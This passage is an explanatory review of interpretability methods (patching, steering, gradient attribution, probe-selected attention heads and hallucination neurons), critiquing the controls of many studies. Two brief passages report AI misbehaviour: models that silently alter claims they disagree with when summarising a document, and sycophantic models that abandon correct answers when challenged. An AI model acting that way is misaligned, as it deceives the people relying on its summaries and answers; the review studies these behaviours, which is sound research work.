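Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third.

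Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The patch used variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

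Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction reduced the margin between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that had no path to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

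In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and criticise the test. In the three-value network, removing the disconnected part of the third value's direction eliminates 80% of its effect, even though Makelov and colleagues consider that direction genuine. This is a strong objection to relying on the removal test alone, but it does not explain why part of an MLP layer had a large effect when the whole layer had none in the same direction.

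*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0), and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole activation raises the margin by 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Patching the perpendicular part lowers the margin by 0.207.

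Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to find such directions. In six small models, DAS with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training it to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess. A difference-in-means truth direction avoids this particular problem because it isn't trained to change the output. For trained directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of the whole activation at the same site. This comparison considers only the size of the effect, so it would miss the misleading direction in the three-value network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

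### Steering

Steering adds a vector at a chosen layer and set of token positions:

h′ = h + αv.

Steering tests whether pushing the activations along a direction v can change the model's behaviour. It does not show that the activations normally vary along v in a way that affects the model's answers. In the three-value network, for example, steering along the second value changes the output, even though that value is the same for every input.

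The dose α has meaning only relative to the length of v. If v is the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements, a dose of 1 moves the average false activation to the average true one. Published doses are often much larger. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied whether models settle on a yes-or-no answer before writing out their reasoning. They took the difference between the mean activations that preceded "yes" and "no" answers, then added up to 20 times that difference at every later token.

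Strong steering can change answers simply by damaging the model, so Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to v. These also changed answers, at a rate that generally levelled off near 50%, as one would expect if the model had begun to guess between two options. At high steering strengths, more responses contained no recognisable answer. Steering along v was still more effective than the control for every model and task, which supports an effect specific to that direction.

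An intervention that damages a model can even make it look more truthful. A model that scores 30% on misleading yes-or-no questions will score about 50% if the intervention reduces it to guessing. Testing only on questions the model originally got wrong makes the problem worse, because guessing corrects about half of them.

The result of an intervention also depends on its token position. A vector added to the last token of a question affects only what the model computes from that token on, whereas a vector added to every token also affects how the model processes the question. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* found that its directions controlled multiple-choice answers only immediately before the output. A null result at one layer and position therefore doesn't rule out an effect at another.

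Even when steering and ablation agree, a direction may not represent what its label suggests. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied models that silently alter claims they disagree with when summarising a document. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ablating one direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 cases, and steering raised the rate of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%. They still did not call it a faithfulness direction, because the words it favours and suppresses separate attributing a claim to a source from contradicting one. They called it an "override direction" instead.

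### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every component separately requires a run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each activation:

change in m ≈ g · (a(source) − a(target)).

The same gradient roughly estimates the effect of zero ablation as −g · c and the effect of steering as αg · v. Unlike a probe score, these estimates depend on how the model computes its answer. They are accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays constant between the old activation and the new one.

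Suppose a neuron has no effect on the margin until its activation reaches 1, then raises the margin linearly by 1 as the activation goes from 1 to 2, and has no further effect above 2. Patching it from 0 to 3 raises the margin by 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the gradient-based estimate is zero. Patching it from 1.5 to 3 raises the margin by 0.5, but the gradient at 1.5 is 1, so the estimate is 1.5. Attention can cause underestimates like the first, because a head with a near-zero attention weight on a token barely responds to a small change there, even if a larger change would make it respond strongly.

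In practice the estimates can be good. Attribution methods were among the best in Mueller and colleagues' comparison of ways to find the components that matter for a task. Tanyel and Ayvaz took the gradient halfway between the two activations, and just before the output their estimates had a median error of 0.05–3.8% of the true effect, depending on the model. The standard version takes the gradient at the starting activation, and on balanced test sets its errors were about twice as large. Researchers can therefore use gradients to draw up a shortlist, but should confirm it by patching. They should also patch some low-ranked components to check whether the estimate missed any that matter.

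### What a convincing test includes

A matched control applies the same intervention to random components or directions. For steering, the control vector should have the same length. For ablation, a control is fairer if it also removes a similar amount of variance. Projecting out a random direction removes on average only 1/d of the variance of d-dimensional activations, while projecting out a probe direction may remove much more. If researchers tune an edit for the chosen heads, they should also tune one for random heads with the same effort.

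A dose curve shows whether the effect grows steadily and whether it appears before the model breaks down. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports one for refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured on 100 prompts at each dose. The ranges below cover four steering vectors.

| Dose | Refusals, steering vectors | Refusals, random direction | Degenerate responses, steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26–27% | 18% | 0% |
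| 4 | 53–54% | 18% | 0% |
| 6 | 95–96% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 | 93–97% | 16% | 3–8% |

Up to a dose of 6, none of the responses were degenerate and the random direction had no comparable effect, so damage can't explain the rise in refusals. A single measurement at a dose of 8 would have been less convincing.

Researchers also need to check the steered text for coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence fell as steering became stronger, and that scores on tests of knowledge and fluency didn't predict when this would happen. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each steering strength for the target behaviour and fluency, and identifies the strengths at which fluency falls too low. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong uniform steering towards honesty also made the text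 less coherent.

The final test should use data that was not used to choose the component, its direction or the strength of the intervention. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when its training sentences contained only a few names. Testing on new names or topics can expose this overfitting, but it does not remove every artefact. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the inflated effects often persisted on held-out examples because the same unnatural shift also worked on them.

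Finally, the measure of truthfulness must not improve just because an intervention makes the model favour one answer word on every statement. Let t be the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", and suppose t is 2 on true statements and −2 on false ones. An intervention that adds 3 to t everywhere gives 5 and 1. This looks like a large improvement if only true statements are tested, but the model now classifies false statements as true as well. The gap between the two values is still 4, so the model separates true from false no better than before. An intervention that changed the values to 3 and −3 would widen the gap to 6. Ahmad and colleagues guarded against this problem by counting a neuron as part of the core only if it supported the correct answer on both true and false statements. Cox and colleagues randomised which answer was option A, which controls for a preference for a letter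 but not for the word "yes".

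## Do attention heads chosen by probe accuracy control truthful answers?

Li and colleagues ranked LLaMA-7B's attention heads by probe accuracy and steered the highest-ranked ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, which suggested that these heads help control truthfulness. Later experiments showed that steering random heads can work as well if the edit is good enough, and that steering the heads with the most accurate probes can make answers much worse.

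### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues' method, inference-time intervention (ITI), steers the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it takes the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, and measures the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. While the model is writing an answer, ITI shifts each chosen head at every new token:

h′ = h + Σ Wᵢ(oᵢ + α σᵢ θᵢ).

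Here oᵢ is the output of head i, Wᵢ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, θᵢ is the direction, σᵢ is the standard deviation and α is the strength. For heads outside the top K, θᵢ is zero. Scaling by σᵢ lets α move every chosen head equally far relative to its normal variation.

After a search on 81 questions, Li and colleagues chose to shift 48 heads at a strength of 15 standard deviations. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time. If that head's outputs are roughly normally distributed, the averages for true and false answers are less than 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the shift is at least ten times the ordinary difference between them.

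The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the proportion of truthful answers by the proportion of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". With directions computed from 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead gave 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%. ITI's gain was larger in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

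Li and colleagues also compared directions and ways of choosing where to intervene, tuning the strength separately for each:

| Intervention on LLaMA-7B | α | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Selected heads, difference in means | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Selected heads, random direction | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
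| All heads, difference in means | 5 | 37.1% | 35.4% |
| Selected single coordinates | 15 | 55.3% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the result of training one probe on the outputs of all heads together and steering the individual coordinates with the largest weights. This gave the most truthful answers, but only about 71% of them were informative, compared with 94% when steering the selected heads. The combined probe was barely more accurate than the best single head's probe (84.4% against 83.3%), so the other heads added mostly redundant information.

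Steering along a random direction had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The evidence that the choice of heads matters is weaker. Steering all heads did worse than steering the selected ones, but no comparison used an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

### Random heads and optimised edits

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added random heads as a control. They steered the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that had the most accurate probes. They also drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed steering vectors for each set in the same way and tried a range of strengths. Steering the probe-selected heads produced significantly higher truthful × informative scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

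This comparison is still weak because the same activations supply both the ranking and the steering vectors. If a head's outputs barely separate true answers from false ones, its steering vector, the difference in means, is mostly noise. Steering may fail even though a better vector at the same head would work. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, to separate the quality of the heads from that of the vectors.

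They found it by fine-tuning on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question. Let π₀ be the probability that the original model gives an answer, π the probability after the edit, y₊ the truthful answer and y₋ the untruthful one. The quantity

ρ = ln[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − ln[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]

measures how far the edit has moved the odds towards the truthful answer. The training objective, called IPO, pushes ρ towards a target of 1/(2τ) by minimising the squared distance between them. ICLR Blogposts' *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the blog version of the study, lists values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds of the truthful answer should rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 and the factor is about 148.

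The edit itself has the form

h′ = h + (a · o) Σ Wᵢbᵢ,

where o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and training learns the vectors a and bᵢ. The sum plays the part of the steering vector, and a · o sets its strength, which can differ from one input to the next. In effect this is a small change to the layer's output weights, of the kind used in LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. To confine the edit to particular heads, Wang and Veitch set bᵢ to zero for all the others.

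The trained edit far outperformed ITI when it could use every head, achieving nearly perfect combined truthfulness and informativeness. It did about as well when restricted to the 16 probe-selected heads, and often just as well when restricted to the same 16 random heads that had performed so poorly with ITI's vectors.

Editing sixteen heads might give the training a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the best result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. At that rate about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, although a sample of 24 is also compatible with 100 or 400. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head matters. A head doesn't need high probe accuracy to be a good place for an edit, but the experiment doesn't show whether heads with high accuracy would succeed more often.

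The probe-selected heads did keep a slight advantage on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. The two measures can disagree. If an edit raises the probability of a truthful answer from 0.001 to 0.003 while an untruthful one stays at 0.002, the multiple-choice result becomes correct, but the model will almost certainly write something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probe-selected heads might be special for what the model "knows" rather than for what it generates, but caution that their results are not rigorous evidence of this. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes learned from the same kind of fixed answers that the multiple-choice test uses.

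### What an edit can force

An optimised edit shows what can be forced at a site, which may have little to do with what the site does when the model runs normally. A rough calculation shows why random heads can be enough. Each head in Alpaca-7B outputs 128 numbers, which its output matrix converts into a vector in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Suppose that pushing the stream in some direction makes later layers produce truthful answers. A head can write only within a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream. If that subspace is oriented at random relative to the useful direction, the best unit vector the head can write has a component of about √(128/4,096) ≈ 0.18 along it. Training can compensate by making the vector 5.7 times as long, provided that the rest of the vector does little harm, so the edit can work even if the head never carried any information about truth.

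The edit may not be entirely local either. As Wang and Veitch describe the procedure, they restrict bᵢ, but not a, to the chosen heads, so a can draw on every head in the layer. The strength of an edit at a single head could therefore depend on information from the other heads.

Because steering random heads also works, successful steering is weak evidence that a model handles truthfulness at a particular site. The probe-selected heads may still have a special role in the unedited model, so ICLR Blogposts goes too far in concluding that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". The same discussion describes weaker and stronger senses of "localised". The weakest is that an edit at the site can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves. The strongest is that the site is unique, or at least necessary, and showing necessity requires ablation or patching rather than steering.

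*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports such a test for a different ability, judging directional relations between things in an image. The study ranked heads by how much patching each one restored the correct behaviour. Ablating the top 12 drastically affected the behaviour, whereas ablating 12 random heads did not. In one model, the behaviour collapsed only after around 200 random heads, or 24% of the total, were ablated. The reverse test, which keeps some heads and ablates the rest, hardly distinguished the two rankings, because the sets large enough to restore the behaviour overlapped heavily. Heads can therefore stand out in a test of necessity even when a test of sufficiency hardly distinguishes them from other heads.

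### Other comparisons with random heads

An earlier study left the probe-selected heads with a clearer advantage. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained one fixed vector for each chosen head, also from pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. They steered 3% of the heads in each model and measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA:

| Model | No edit | Random heads | Probe-selected heads |
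|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

In Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, random heads produced more than 90% of the gain from probe-selected heads, but in Llama 2-7B they produced only 63%. These results average two runs, so the size of the Llama 2-7B gap is uncertain, though Wang and Veitch also found a slight advantage for probe-selected heads on multiple choice. LoFiT's vectors were less flexible because they stayed the same for every input, and a less flexible edit may depend more on where it is applied. On a task about family relationships, random heads outperformed heads selected by probes for that task in all three models, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

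Yin and colleagues trained a set of factors that scale each head's output up or down, then picked the heads with the largest factors. This ranking depends on how the heads affect the model's answers. It gave the best TruthfulQA results in all three models, although its lead over probe selection in Llama 2-13B was only 0.2 points.

Two rankings that rely on prediction can pick different heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a nonlinear classifier to score each head. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its top 48 heads had minimal overlap with the top 48 by linear probe, though two random sets of 48 from this model's 784 heads would share only about three. REAL improved on ITI's truthfulness results by an average of 20% in relative terms. But REAL still ranks heads by how well their activations separate good answers from bad, so the improvement doesn't show that causal selection works better.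 REAL also steers the higher-ranked heads more strongly, which may account for part of the improvement.

*ChainSearch* (2026) selected heads by how well their activations separated correct from incorrect reasoning on a synthetic task, and found that steering them had no consistent advantage over steering random heads. Reversing the steering direction also made no consistent difference, so the vectors may have had too little useful effect for any choice of heads to help.

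*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that abandon an answer when the user challenges it. Steering heads along probe directions lowered two sycophancy rates to 34.4% and 25.0%, compared with 45.1% and 42.7% for random directions. Like the random direction in Li and colleagues' experiment, this control supports the choice of direction but doesn't test the choice of heads.

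### Ranking heads by their effect on the first token

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, replaced probe accuracy with an estimate of how each head affects the first token of the answer. They gave the models mathematics problems and told them to answer directly. For each head, they computed the difference in mean output at the last prompt token between problems the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. The label is therefore whether the model's answer was correct, not whether a statement was true.

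Their score takes three steps to derive. As in ITI, each unit of steering strength adds the vector

δ = σWθ

to the residual stream. The model's last matrix, U, converts the residual stream into a logit for every possible token. Leaving out the final rescaling and everything that later layers do, δ therefore changes the logits by Uδ. To decide which changes are desirable, Dutta and colleagues compared how often each token comes first in correct and in incorrect answers:

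Δp = p(correct) − p(incorrect).

The score is the dot product of the two,

s = Δp · Uδ.

A head scores high when steering it favours tokens that tend to open correct answers over those that tend to open incorrect ones. Suppose "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, while "$" opens 10% and 50%. Their entries in Δp are 0.4 and −0.4. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.5, the head scores 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.4. If steering raises both logits by 1, the head scores zero, however accurately a probe can read correctness from it.

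Dutta and colleagues steered the eight heads with the highest scores in a band of late layers. For comparison, they applied ITI to the eight heads with the most accurate probes in the whole model.

| Model and dataset | No steering | Probe-selected heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
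| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

COMPASS improved accuracy in all nine cases, while steering the probe-selected heads reduced it in eight. On MATH-500, steering those heads reduced accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen, according to the paper's text. The starting accuracies in its results table are slightly higher.

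The ranking only partly explains the losses. A strength of zero would leave accuracy unchanged, so a weak enough shift can't lower it by 20 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result, which suggests that even the weakest setting was too strong for those heads. Depth may matter too, because a large shift in a middle layer can disrupt all the layers after it, whereas the COMPASS heads are close to the output.

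A fairer comparison keeps the layers and steering strength fixed. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% without steering, 45.0% with the eight COMPASS heads steered, and 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers steered. Steering the COMPASS heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. The advantage over random heads is about 20 problems out of 500, which is modest evidence for the COMPASS ranking. These controls don't include the heads with the most accurate probes in the same layers, so they don't test whether the COMPASS score selects better heads than probe accuracy does at equal depth.

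The effects on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, were larger. Steering one head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering eight. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 46.8%. These heads can almost certainly influence whether the model answers correctly.

Steering seems to work by making the model start solving the problem step by step. One problem asks how much milk 30 sheep produce if half of them give 1 kg each and the other half 2 kg each. Without steering, Llama answered 15 kg. With steering, it began "To find the total milk collected", worked through each half and reached the correct total of 45 kg. Answer lengths also fit this explanation, since Gemma's answers on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, grew from an average of 3 tokens to 51.

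A head can make the model show its working without representing whether any particular answer is correct. Showing working and answering correctly go together in this data because written working helps with arithmetic. Requiring the model to answer with only a number would help separate them, since a head that only starts derivations should then lose most of its benefit. Such a head would also be unlikely to help with questions that need no derivation, such as what the capital of Australia is.

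Another limitation of the score is that it counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, although heads in earlier layers act largely through later layers. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive scores in each layer added up to almost nothing in the first two thirds of the network, and concluded that heads there contribute little to the output. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the score omits those heads' effects through later layers. Their search didn't test the conclusion either, because it considered only bands of late layers that extend to the end of the network. It selected the last layer in Llama and the last two in Qwen. Attribution patching would include the indirect effects, but it requires computing gradients through the later layers.

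### Small differences, stable rankings

Probe accuracy may be a poor guide to which heads to steer partly because it differs little between heads. All the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, so if truth is readable there, many of them can detect it. *HalluTracer* found that random heads predict truth almost as well as top-ranked ones. Even choosing the worst-ranked head in every layer lowered AUROC by at most 3.7 percentage points. The probe outputs were also redundant, with the 28 or 32 heads in a layer varying about as much as 3.5 to 5.7 independent signals would.

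Those comparisons average one head per layer across the whole network, which can hide a weak head. The heads in a layer still had similar AUROCs when measured individually, with a standard deviation of 5–7% of the mean. However, these scores come from the training examples, where overfitting can inflate a weak probe's score. The redundancy is therefore well supported for a detector that combines layers, but less well supported for individual heads, many of which scored near chance in LLaMA-7B.

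Small differences between heads can still be reproducible. *The Truth Stays in the Family* compared each head's probe accuracy in a base language model with the same head's accuracy in versions fine-tuned to handle images. "Truth" here means faithfulness to the context, because the probes separate answers that fit a supplied text or image from answers that don't. Within a family of models, the correlation between heads' scores was 0.77–0.98. When the study probed Vicuna-7B and its image-handling descendants on different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51–0.64, compared with 0.04–0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Depth alone can't explain the ranking, because Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads and their scores barely correlate.

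This persistence makes it unlikely that the ranking is mostly noise, but it is weak evidence that the heads control truthful answers. Fine-tuning hardly altered the heads: by the study's measure, their weights differed by about 0.03 between related models, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Almost any property of a head would survive such a small change, including information that later layers don't use. It would help to know whether probe scores for an irrelevant property, such as answer length, persist just as strongly.

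The study intervened by amplifying heads in proportion to their scores. On HaluEval, a test of telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.0% and left Vicuna-7B's almost unchanged (38.9% before, 38.5% after). The test presents a correct or a hallucinated answer at random, so guessing should give 50% accuracy. All four figures are below that, so damage that pushed a model toward guessing could also have raised its score.

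A control with random amplification reduced accuracy on questions about the contents of images. In LLaVA-NeXT, a model derived from Vicuna, accuracy was 87.7% without intervention, 88.3% with the real scores and 87.1% with random ones. But the control could change the heads' outputs much more than the intervention did. It multiplied each head's output by between 0 and 2, while the real scores multiplied it by between 1 and 1.3. Shuffling the real scores among the heads would have kept the size of the changes the same and tested only whether it matters which heads receive them.

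The study also tried ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where it raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 56.4% to 57.6%, as judged by GPT-5.1. Amplifying heads by their scores gave 55.4% or 56.9%, depending on which model supplied the scores. Neither method came close to the gain that Li and colleagues reported for Alpaca.

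## Do the neurons that predict hallucination cause it?

The same question arises for single neurons as for attention heads. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict when it will hallucinate, or give a fluent but false answer. It also found that scaling these neurons up or down changes the model's behaviour. Later studies reproduced the prediction, but most found that changing the neurons had little or no effect on whether the model's answers are correct.

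### Choosing H-neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those it declined to answer. The label is therefore whether the answer was correct. They used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name, rather than filler such as "The answer is".

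For each MLP neuron, the researchers computed a contribution score called CETT:

CETT = |z| · ‖w‖ / ‖h‖.

Here z is the neuron's activation, w is the vector that it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and h is the combined output of all the neurons in the layer. A neuron with an activation of −2 and a vector of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 10, scores 0.1. The score does not depend on the sign of the activation. Gao and colleagues call it a measure of causal efficacy, but it does not reflect what later layers do with the neuron's output.

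They averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens, and separately over all other tokens, and trained a logistic regression on the results. The positive examples were the answer tokens of wrong answers. Everything else was negative, which discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active throughout a response. Training minimised

prediction error + λ Σ|θⱼ|,

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, and they made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model.

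The selection used some causal evidence as well as correlational evidence. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without getting more TriviaQA questions wrong.

### Prediction does not depend on a few neurons

The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for four of the six models, with the accuracy of an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

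| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Across all models and datasets, the H-neurons predicted hallucination better than the random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist. The classifiers also predicted errors better than chance in the base models, before any instruction tuning, so the pattern probably dates from pretraining.

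The random sets in this comparison contained only about nine neurons each, or 0.002% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Nine random neurons may carry little information even if thousands of neurons in the model predict errors.

Larger random sets do much better. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons at the last token of the prompt by how far their average contributions differed between correct and hallucinated answers. Probes on several thousand top-ranked neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in three models, while probes on random sets of the same size averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. On TriviaQA, selection helped in sets of 256 neurons or fewer, most of all in the smallest. The ranking therefore finds an efficient set of predictors, but other neurons also carry the information.

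Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found the same pattern in four models answering medical questions. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.767–0.863, and probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer came within 0.007 of them. But the data pool four question sets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B, for example, was wrong on 61% of one set and 4.5% of another. A detector that only identified a question's set and ranked the sets by error rate would have an AUROC of 0.72 for BioMistral (the actual probe scored 0.808), 0.77 for Meditron (0.796), 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA (0.767) and 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.863). For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, nearly all of the probe's score could come from identifying the question set, which is probably easy to do from almost any group of neurons.

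### Prediction across domains

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found that classifiers based on H-neurons predict errors less well outside the domain they were trained on. The study used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained a separate L1 classifier for each of six domains. The mean AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different ones. Classifiers transferred better between some domains, such as law and science, where AUROCs were about 0.7.

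These domains differ in more than subject. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge conduct, and the code task is to detect vulnerabilities. An error on any of them is a misjudgement, not an invented fact. When Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, moved classifiers between three datasets of factual questions, all six transfers were better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. H-neurons therefore seem to generalise between kinds of factual question better than between kinds of task. (Probe directions have transfer problems of their own.)

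Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers did worse than chance when transferred to another domain. On moral questions, a classifier trained on code in Nemotron-4B had an AUROC of 0.210, and two classifiers in Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.256 and 0.332. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict hallucination in one domain predict correct answers in another. For tasks with two possible answers, there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a model errs on code mostly by answering "yes" and on moral questions mostly by answering "no". A neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" will then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, although it has nothing to do with hallucination. Chance may also contribute, because some test sets had as few as 26 questions and the Nemotron classifier scored only 0.563 on code itself.

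### Why the L1 penalty picks arbitrary neurons

The L1 penalty makes it hard to locate a signal in the model. As with the duplicate coordinates in the toy model, a classifier can split its weight between two identical neurons in any way without changing its predictions. If the weights must add up to 1, the L1 penalty, |θ₁| + |θ₂|, is 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so it favours none of them. An L2 penalty, θ₁² + θ₂², is 1 for the first two and 0.5 for the third, so it favours splitting the weight.

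If two neurons are nearly identical, the L1 classifier tends to put all the weight on whichever fits the training sample slightly better, and a different sample may reverse the choice. The discarded neuron then looks irrelevant even though it carries almost the same information.

Cavus and colleagues designed five diagnostics for this problem and applied them to Gemma 3 4B, which Gao and colleagues had also used. Their L1 classifiers kept only 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons.

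| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of chosen neurons with others | more than 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with an unchosen neuron | 19 of 22 do |
| Overlap between classifiers fitted to resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Share of L1-chosen neurons that also rank highest under L2 | below 50% | 0–25% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | no greater effect | 47.2% accuracy, against 48.2% |
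| Overlap between neurons chosen on different datasets | near zero | 4, 1 and 0 shared neurons for the three pairs |

Overlap is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. Two sets of ten with six neurons in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, but the results are clear enough that the exact values hardly matter. Vaddi and Vaddi also found a mean overlap of only 0.467 when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds.

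The selection isn't random, however. The classifiers for TriviaQA and BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, selected four of the same neurons, far more than two random selections from 348,160 neurons would share. One of the four, in layer 16, was also selected in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. The classifiers apparently pick from recurring groups of neurons but don't identify a unique set.

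Zeroing the chosen neurons also leaves their near-duplicates in place, so a null result is weak evidence about the group as a whole.

### What the scaling experiment measured

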